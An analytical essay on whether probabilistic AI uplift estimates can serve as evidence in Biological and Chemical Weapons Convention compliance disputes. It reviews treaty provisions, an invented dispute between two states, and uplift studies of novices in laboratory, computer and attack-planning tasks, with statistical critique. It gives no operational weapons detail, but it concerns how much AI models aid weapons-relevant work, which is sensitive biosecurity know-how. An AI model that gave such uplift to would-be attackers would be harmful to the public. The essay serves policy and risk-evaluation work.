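# Probabilistic uplift estimates as evidence in weapons treaty compliance disputes

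## What treaty compliance disputes decide and what counts as evidence in them

Nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). A compliance dispute begins when one member accuses another of breaking that promise, for example by making, stockpiling or transferring an agent, or by failing to stop someone within its borders from doing so. Good evidence is usually hard to get. According to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), Filippa Lentzos's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), some 25 states probably had an offensive biological weapons programme at some point in the past century. Most of these programmes were small and apparently short-lived, and outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

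AI companies and research institutes now produce a different kind of evidence about the same weapons, in the form of uplift estimates. Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes a person's or group's chance of success, or their performance, relative to a stated baseline. Researchers usually measure it by giving the same task to people who have the model and people who have only the baseline, such as the internet without AI.

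A government with a compliance complaint might well want to submit a probabilistic uplift estimate to a treaty body. How much the estimate would help its case depends on what the treaties prohibit, who judges a breach, and what the estimate is meant to prove.

### What the treaties prohibit

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs overview *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection and the prevention of disease. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed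 to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article I does not mention use, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the ban extends to it.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may hold a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine, but another would break the treaty by holding the same strain for use as a weapon.

The CWC works in much the same way. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals from which people make them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then the "types and quantities" must fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are

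- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion: it bans agents and chemicals according to purpose, type and quantity, and not by a closed list. The CWC does come with lists, three Schedules of chemicals, but these exist to settle what inspectors routinely check. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a chemical on no list at all is still a weapon if someone intends it for a weapons purpose. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the CWC.)

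A town may lawfully keep tanks of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if soldiers release it to choke people. *What is a CW*, an explainer from the disarmament website The Trench, uses chlorine to show that the ban depends on the purpose, not the chemical itself. The intention to use the gas as a weapon is enough, even if no one releases it. Quantity matters because it can be evidence of that intention. For example, a town that uses ten tonnes a year but holds a thousand would need to explain why.

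Purpose cannot be observed directly, so an accuser trying to prove a breach of the rule has to infer it from a state's facilities, materials, quantities, people, orders or stated intentions, which together can be called programme evidence. The inference is harder in biology because biological agents occur in nature and reproduce, so inspectors cannot add up what went into a plant and what came out, as they can with many chemicals. A British working paper quoted by UNIDIR describes compliance with the BWC as a matter of "transparency, insight and candour" more than of counting fermenters. Some defensive research also closely resembles offensive research, so two governments can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about what it is for.

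### Who decides whether a state has complied

Most disputes run through a handful of provisions:

- Under BWC Article III, a state may not transfer biological weapons, or in any way help or encourage others to make or acquire them.
- Under BWC Article IV, it must take the national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.
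- Under BWC Article V, states must consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise over the treaty, and any one of them may request a formal consultative meeting open to all.
- Under BWC Article VI, a state that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation that the Council opens.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a state may demand clarification from another state or request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in that state.

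The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has counterparts to the first two BWC provisions. In its *Article I*, states promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. They must also enforce the ban on persons within their jurisdiction, which according to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes legal persons, such as companies, as well as natural ones.

The two treaties have similar prohibitions on paper but very different institutions. States declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the OPCW, whose inspectors check the declarations on site. A state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The inspectors' sole purpose in a challenge inspection is to determine facts, and the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then considers whether non-compliance has occurred.

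No international body verifies compliance with the BWC. The treaty's drafters deliberately left the word "verification" out of its text after negotiation. A small Implementation Support Unit helps states carry out the treaty but has no power to investigate. According to UNIDIR, each state has in practice relied on its own resources to judge whether the others comply. A collective finding of breach could come only from the Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes.

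States have been trying to narrow this gap since 2022, when a BWC review conference created a Working Group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. Under the mandate in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group must adopt its conclusions by consensus and send them to the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027. The group's December 2025 session closed without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and the work continued into 2026.

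The Implementation Support Unit calculated that by late August 2026 delegations had agreed or were close to agreeing on 93.5 percent of the draft. Richard Guthrie reports this figure in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). He also quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

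The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* gives 11 December as its closing date. Delegations arrived without an agreed report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he also warned them that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability more accessible.

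Even if the Geneva talks succeeded completely, the BWC would still have no inspectors. The draft provides for further talks on verification in an open-ended working group, and on 21 August delegations settled much of what those talks would cover. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the compromise follows the structure of Article I, covering prohibited activities, then agents and toxins with their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. States that want verification and states wary of it have therefore agreed to discuss the traditional kinds of facts. The draft also contains a mechanism for reviewing advances in science and technology. Uplift research would probably fit better there, because a body that reviews technology in general does not have to decide whether anyone broke the treaty.

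### Three senses of standing

A dispute is a different setting because a particular state stands accused. An uplift estimate offered as evidence there raises at least three questions: whether it is admissible, meaning a state may submit it; whether it is relevant, meaning it bears on the disputed fact; and whether it is sufficient, meaning it can support a finding on its own. An estimate can meet one of these tests and fail another.

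Admissibility is the easiest requirement to satisfy, and a government can very likely submit a statistical study as evidence. Neither BWC Article V nor CWC Article IX contains exclusionary rules like those that let a judge in a criminal trial keep weak or prejudicial evidence from the jury. BWC Article V covers "any problems" that arise in relation to the convention. Under CWC Article IX, a state that requests a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. The rule against unfounded requests is meant to prevent abuse of the procedure and does not restrict the type of evidence.

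Which evidence is relevant depends on the accusation. An order for industrial fermenters can help show whether a state is producing an agent, but it has little to do with whether the state's police ignored a warning about a lone poisoner.

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the standard of proof, which is how certain a body must be before it states that something happened. Neither of the two articles sets one. The problem is harder under the BWC because each state judges for itself, and evidence that convinces one government may not convince another. States disagreed in this way in 1997 over Cuba's charge that the United States had released a crop pest over Cuban territory. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) recounts that the consultation ended without a definitive conclusion.

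Uplift estimates are risk-based evidence, meaning evidence about how likely a kind of event is across a population, as opposed to what a named actor did. Such evidence is not inferior. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes how chemical weapons could re-emerge through state programmes, terrorist or criminal groups, or lone individuals, and how people could make them in purpose-built laboratories or even at home. A study of what untrained people can do with an AI model is useful evidence about the lone individual. But the accused in a treaty dispute is always a state, so someone has to show how evidence about individuals bears on the case against that state.

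### The test case

The following dispute is invented, and its purpose is to let the same piece of evidence meet each procedure in turn.

In a hypothetical case, States A and B are parties to both treaties, and a company in State B releases an AI model to the public. State A tells an international forum that the model raises an untrained person's chance of completing a hazardous laboratory workflow from 5 percent, using the internet without AI, to 15 percent. The workflow yields a toxin. Toxins are chemicals that living organisms produce, and they fall under both treaties, so State A can bring its complaint under either one.

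Suppose for the moment that the figures are right. If 100 untrained people attempted the workflow with the internet alone, about 5 would finish it. With the model, about 15 would. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, is 15/5, or 3. The absolute difference is 10 percentage points. A's ambassador can therefore say that the model triples the danger, B's ambassador can reply that 85 people in 100 still fail, and both will have the arithmetic on their side. (The word "danger" is already a stretch. The figures concern people who finish a laboratory task, and finishing a task is some way short of hurting anyone.)

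In version one, the programme claim, A says that B runs a prohibited weapons programme. The parties dispute whether B itself has developed, produced, acquired or kept toxins of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose explains. A would ordinarily prove this with evidence of the programme, such as a production line, a purchase record, a defector or a set of orders. A has instead brought a measurement of untrained people using a commercial product. These people need not work for B or have ever been there, and any weapons scientists B employs are presumably trained. A may still submit the estimate, but B will attack its relevance first.

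In version two, the prevention claim, A says that B failed to prevent misuse because it let the company release the model without adequate safeguards. A relies on BWC Article IV and on the CWC duty to enforce the ban on persons and companies, so it does not have to find a secret laboratory. The dispute is about B's conduct as a regulator, including whether B knew or should have known of the risk and whether it failed to take measures reasonably available to it. Lawyers call the duty to take reasonable measures against a harm due diligence, and they judge it by conduct and not only by result. A also has to establish the size of the risk, so the estimate matters far more than it does when A alleges a programme.

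B can still reply that Article IV obliges states to prevent people from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons, and that A has not shown that anyone did any of these things. The article also does not mention software or advice. A would answer that "prevent" has to mean acting before the weapon exists, and could cite UNIDIR, which treats "prevent" as a much more stringent criterion than "prohibit". But even on A's reading, a rise from 5 to 15 percent does not show which safeguards B should have required, or whether they would have lowered the 15 percent by much.

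## How uplift is measured and what the estimates say

To assess State A's claim that a model raises success from 5 to 15 percent, State B would want to know who took the test, what they had to do, and what the group with the 5 percent success rate was using. Published studies differ on all three, which is a large part of why their results look so far apart.

### How a study produces a number

Most uplift studies recruit novices, because the usual worry is that a model could stand in for training that a would-be attacker lacks. Researchers draw the line in different places. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, and half of the people they enrolled came from biological fields. For most of the weapon types they studied,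 Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but turned away anyone with a completed degree in it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The researchers then divide the participants into a control group, which has only the baseline, and a treatment group, which also has the model. If they assign people at random, differences in talent and effort even out on average, and the model becomes the most likely explanation for any remaining gap. If the baseline is the internet without AI, the researchers have to block AI tools for the control group, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues did this with firewalls on both the devices and the network.

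Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every task is a stand-in, such as a permitted laboratory procedure, a set of exam questions or a written plan. Scoring depends on the task. A machine can count living cells and an answer key can settle a multiple-choice question, but a person has to judge whether a plan looks workable. Researchers also need a decision rule, which sets how large and how certain a gap in scores must be before they call it uplift. Careful researchers register the rule publicly before they see any results, because anyone who checks enough outcomes will eventually find one where the model seems to help.

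Let p0 be the success rate in the control group and p1 the success rate in the treatment group. In the test case, the difference p1 − p0 is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio p1 / p0 is 3. A ratio means little without its baseline, because a model that triples a success rate may have raised it from 5 to 15 percent or from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

A trial yields only an estimate of the ratio, and researchers attach an interval to show how far off the estimate could be. One pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues is a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Here is what that does to an assumed baseline of 5 percent:

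| Risk ratio | Success rate with the model | Change from 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 3.7 percent | −1.3 points |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 7.1 percent | +2.1 points |
| 2.62 (high end) | 13.1 percent | +8.1 points |

At the low end of the range, users did slightly worse with the model, and at the high end their success more than doubled. State A's 15 percent is slightly above the top of the range.

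The table applies the same risk ratio at every baseline, but that ratio cannot hold in general. About 55 percent of the control group in the same trial passed one of the easier tasks, and 2.62 times 55 percent is 144 percent. Partly for this reason, statisticians often use odds instead. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. In the test case it is (0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 3.4, close to the risk ratio of 3. The gap between the two ratios widens as success becomes more common. A rise from 50 to 75 percent is a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3, so anyone who wants to make the effect look larger has an incentive to quote the odds ratio and call it "times more likely".

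### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, it had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so they may have helped the novices more than the products on sale would have.

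The participants faced five tasks that together imitate the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

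The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so chance easily explains the slightly lower rate in the group with the models.

Other results favored the model group, which had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. If the models made no difference, the probability of a gap in success rates at least that large (the P value) would be 0.059, just above the customary 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions,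 the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent, with a P value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The figure of 1.42 comes from a further analysis in which Hong and colleagues, having seen how few people finished, combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the data. It is the estimated ratio for a typical task of this sort, with an 85.5 percent probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates are reasonable, but the researchers chose the method after seeing the results, and completing a typical laboratory task falls far short of making a weapon. In a dispute, A and B could accurately quote 1.42 and 0.79 respectively from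 the same trial.

Neither side could settle the matter by pointing to the lack of a significant difference, because the trial had too little statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, and about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that gap. Far fewer people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control group's actual rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a rise to about 12 percent. The trial would therefore have missed a near doubling of the completion rate about 64 percent of the time.

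The trial's main result rests on small counts. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing it. Two more successes would have raised the model group from 4 to 6 of 77, or 7.8 percent, and put it ahead of the comparison group.

State A's figures would face the same check. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the customary 5 percent significance level, is

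n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Detecting a rise from 5 percent (p0) to 15 percent (p1) requires an n of about 137 people per group. State A would need a trial almost twice the size of the largest one on record before State B had to take such a rise seriously as a laboratory finding. With 20 people in each group, one participant's result changes the group's rate by 5 percentage points.

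The trial was also artificial, in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a lone novice would have to find, and it let people attempt the steps as separate exercises. But it banned study outside the sessions, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to the models, although photographs might have helped them see why an experiment was failing. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that took part in the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

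One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which also had a representative on the trial's advisory board. A government looking for bias could object to this, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding and advance registration make it hard to see how they could have biased the result.

Expense is a more serious obstacle to repeating the trial during a dispute. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

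### What the transcripts showed

After the trial, some commentators took the result as proof that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through hands-on practice and cannot get from text. On that view, better models would not help much. Others thought the models of 2025 had not been good enough.

The transcripts partly support the second group. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It examines a step in the DNA assembly task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, of which only some were correct. According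 to their notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempts, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41 percent. If only the original four had chosen incorrectly, the rate would have been 12 in 56, or 21 percent. The novices were therefore better at the bench work, and were getting worse advice, than the headline result implied.

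Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so a new trial might well find more uplift. If all 60 people had received good advice and done as well as the 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is surely too high, since people who choose the right pieces are probably also more careful at the bench. It also leaves out the control group, which is needed to measure uplift. No one has yet put novices in a laboratory with the 2026 models and counted how many finish. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect that the effect has grown since 2025, but it doesn't give State A a number to use.

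### Answers at a computer

Uplift appears much larger in studies that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study for Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one task under one of the two conditions.

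After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. These figures are very close to State A's but do not support them, because they are percentages of correct answers, while State A's are percentages of people who finish a laboratory workflow. Answering some questions correctly does not amount to completing part of a workflow.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the accuracy rates of 17 percent with models and 5 percent without give a ratio of only about 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which is how they label its interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Multiplying the odds at 5 percent by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 percent, close to what they report. Comparing 4.16 directly with Active Site's 1.42, which is a risk ratio, would therefore wrongly suggest that the computer tasks showed three times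 the effect.

The study is still informative. Novices with models scored 27.7 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without them and 22.2 percent for experts using the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so some novices were evidently lowering the models' scores. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, which bears on A's prevention claim.

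One of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, showed no benefit. The control group scored 58.2 percent and the model group 53.4 percent, a difference well within chance. Both groups had been given the scientific paper that documents the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the part of the job where models help most, finding the right source. If they are right, uplift depends on how good the baseline is, and access to better sources would reduce it even if the model stayed the same.

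### Graded plans and developers' thresholds

Much of the evidence that concerns weapons directly comes from written plans that experts grade. Gupta and colleagues ran a large study of this type at Amazon, with 527 participants and a model that Amazon had not yet released. Each participant played an imaginary attacker and planned an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. One group used the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one.

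Each plan's scores were based on four to six gradings by experts who did not know whether the model had contributed to the plan. They scored qualities such as technical accuracy, completeness and the probability that a step would succeed. Gupta and colleagues would call uplift material only if at least one measure improved by 10 percent or more of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones.

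Only the radiological plans met the rule. This result is awkward for a dispute under the BWC or the CWC, because neither treaty covers radiological weapons. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types. People who revised the chemical plans improved some operational points but not the science.

The same study also contains figures that sound far more alarming. Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to or better than an expert's in 19 percent of the biological cases they sampled and 69 percent of the chemical ones. A government could quote the 69 percent and leave out the finding of no material uplift. Both results can be true, because a person can receive excellent instructions and still write a plan no better than one they could have written with a search engine. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer crossed the threshold in any domain,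 so even the radiological finding applies only to a version the public never received.

All of these scores are opinions about attacks that nobody carried out, including the 7 percent chance of delivering a weapon that the graders gave the biological plans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard it as unavoidable.

Anthropic has tested experts as well as novices. In 2025 it reported that people with doctoral training did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction exercise with its Claude Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with model access and 0.37 without it, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The participants in these trials are closer than novices to the people a state programme would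 employ, but the trials are small, and the 0.64 is a mark for written work, not a probability of success.

Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Most large developers now publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of precautions. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

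A company can reasonably act on results from so few people. If it tightens its safeguards and later learns that the model was harmless, it has lost some money and inconvenienced some biologists. A threshold judgement is a choice about how much risk to accept under uncertainty, and it may rest on evidence much too weak to support a public accusation. State A might nevertheless present the decision as an admission that the model is dangerous.

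### When the baseline is another model

Measured uplift depends as much on the comparison as on the model. Reflection AI, an American developer, released its Beam model in 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3, and no group worked without AI.

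The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. These averages are misleading because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups is not significant.

It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores make that plausible for this exercise, but the trial cannot establish it. No one measured how well the same people would have done with a search engine, so the trial can at most show that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 did. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means no material increase over comparable open models.

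Comparing each new model with the one before it is a sensible way for a developer to decide whether one more release changes anything, but it can understate the total risk. Suppose each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by a factor of 1.25 over the previous one. Each increase looks small by itself, but together they multiply the success rate by 1.25⁵, or about 3, raising a baseline of 5 percent to about 15 percent.

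State B could therefore answer State A's claim of a threefold uplift with a ratio of 1.25, and both figures could be correct for the same model because they use different baselines. The two governments would have to agree on a baseline before they could compare their estimates. That choice may depend largely on whether the rival model was already lawfully available to everyone, because this affects what B's regulators could have prevented.

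### Forecasts of epidemics

None of these studies measures the chance of an attack. To estimate the risk of an epidemic from a laboratory result, one has to guess how many people want to cause one, whether they could obtain what they need, and whether anyone would stop them. Some researchers have collected such guesses from experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

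Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median estimate was 1.5 percent. Most respondents expected AI to match such a team after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

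The institute later surveyed a new panel of 77 people about the Active Site trial, after AI had already passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that this panel's median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The two surveys used different panels, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. Even so, a higher median would be expected if people revised their views as the earlier respondents had said they would, so the 1.5 percent figure should not be taken as the current risk.

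The second panel also predicted the trial's results. Its median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks, but 6.6 and 5.2 percent did. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 percent.

Three months later, 65 members of the panel learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5 percent without models and 25 percent with them. The median rose to 0.7 percent. These respondents therefore judged that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because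 an epidemic depends on much more than laboratory skill. State A's tripling is a smaller gain, so "triples the danger" would overstate what these forecasters believe.

The experts' estimates varied enormously around the medians, so B could find a respectable expert to support almost any figure. Before the panel learned the results, the middle half of its outbreak estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, though the range narrowed in the second round.

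Another method builds the forecast from parts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events to convert a gain in capability into an annual risk. In its central example, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. This raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point increase in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

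The calculation of 12,000 deaths does not apply to the test case, even though State A's figures also differ by 10 points. It concerns the ability to make an entire virus, it also includes help with planning, and most of the deaths come from contagion. The workflow in the test case produces a toxin, which does not spread from person to person.

Forecasts may be more useful to A as evidence about whether preventive measures work, which a claim of failed prevention needs, although they are only expert opinion. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent in a world where AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if models were also protected against users trying to get round their safeguards and companies selling synthetic genetic material were required to screen for misuse.

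### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

These studies measure different quantities, so averaging their results into one estimate for A's case would be improper.

| Source | Comparison | What the number describes | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Models and internet, against internet | People who finish laboratory tasks | Measurement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models, against internet | Correct answers to problems | Measurement |
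| Gupta and colleagues | Model, against internet | Quality of written attack plans | Graders' opinions |
| Reflection AI | Beam, against Kimi K3 | Points for a written laboratory plan | A grader's opinion, using fixed criteria |
| Parry and colleagues | Before and after trial results, real or imagined | Chance of a large outbreak | Forecast |

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute uses it for help that AI gives to bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the word, means changes between one model version and the next. The paper warns that policymakers cannot combine findings based on different definitions and outcomes. It also proposes a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a P value below 0.005 instead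 of 0.05. Active Site's best result for a single task had a P value of 0.025, so it would not meet this threshold.

This does not mean that A should rely only on measurements. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. Studies have to rely more on judgement the closer they come to assessing an actual attack. A count of living cells is about as reliable as evidence gets, but growing cells is far from having a weapon. A grader who estimates the chance that an entire attack would succeed is addressing the question governments care about, but with much less evidence.

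A submission could present the different kinds of evidence together if it labelled each one and gave its baseline, its participants and the date of the model. It could not put them on one scale or meaningfully average their headline ratios, because they measure different things. The ratios range from about 0.06, for Beam's average score relative to Kimi K3's, to 4.16, for answers at a computer.

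## What an uplift estimate can show about a particular state's programme

Suppose State B accepts that the model raises untrained people's success at the toxin workflow from 5 to 15 percent. State A has then established how much the model helps people like those tested. B took no part in the test, so to support its claim about B's programme, A still has to show that B made, acquired or kept toxins for a hostile purpose.

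Governments often accuse each other on the basis of probabilities, and A might cite this practice in reply. Intelligence agencies rarely know for certain that another state has a weapons programme, so they report that it "likely" or "probably" has one. But the probability behind "likely" is of a different sort from the 15 percent in A's estimate.

### The probability of a fact and the chance of an event

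In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for his fellow CIA analysts, Sherman Kent describes an officer briefing others on aerial photographs. The officer points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs show beyond doubt. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The people who built it know whether it is, but the officer has to infer the answer from circumstantial evidence, such as the presence of only military aircraft. Kent puts the probability at about 90 percent. The officer then predicts that the country will probably lengthen the runways sooner or later. Nobody can know this yet, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

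The claim that B has a prohibited programme, like the claim that the airfield is military, is already true or false, and some officials in B know which. If A calls it 60 percent probable, the number describes how strongly A's evidence supports the claim. An uplift estimate describes how often people succeed at a task, and A can use it to predict how often others will. If A's spies read every file in B's defence ministry, the probability that B has a programme would move close to 0 or 100 percent, but the uplift estimate would still be 15 percent.

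Kent had learned how badly people can misread such judgements. In March 1951 he and his colleagues wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

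American agencies now work from a fixed scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1 to 5 percent |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5 to 20 percent |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20 to 45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55 percent |
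| Likely, probable | 55 to 80 percent |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80 to 95 percent |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95 to 99 percent |

Under the directive, analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how good they think the underlying evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can judge a programme likely and have little confidence in that judgement, but may not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

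People can use the same vocabulary for uplift research, and A could mislead others or itself by doing so. Hong and colleagues calculated an 85.5 percent probability that AI models improve novices' success at a typical laboratory task, which is "very likely" on the American scale. "AI models very likely help novices in the laboratory" would be a fair summary of that calculation. Like an intelligence judgement, it gives the probability of a fact, but the fact is about AI models rather than B.

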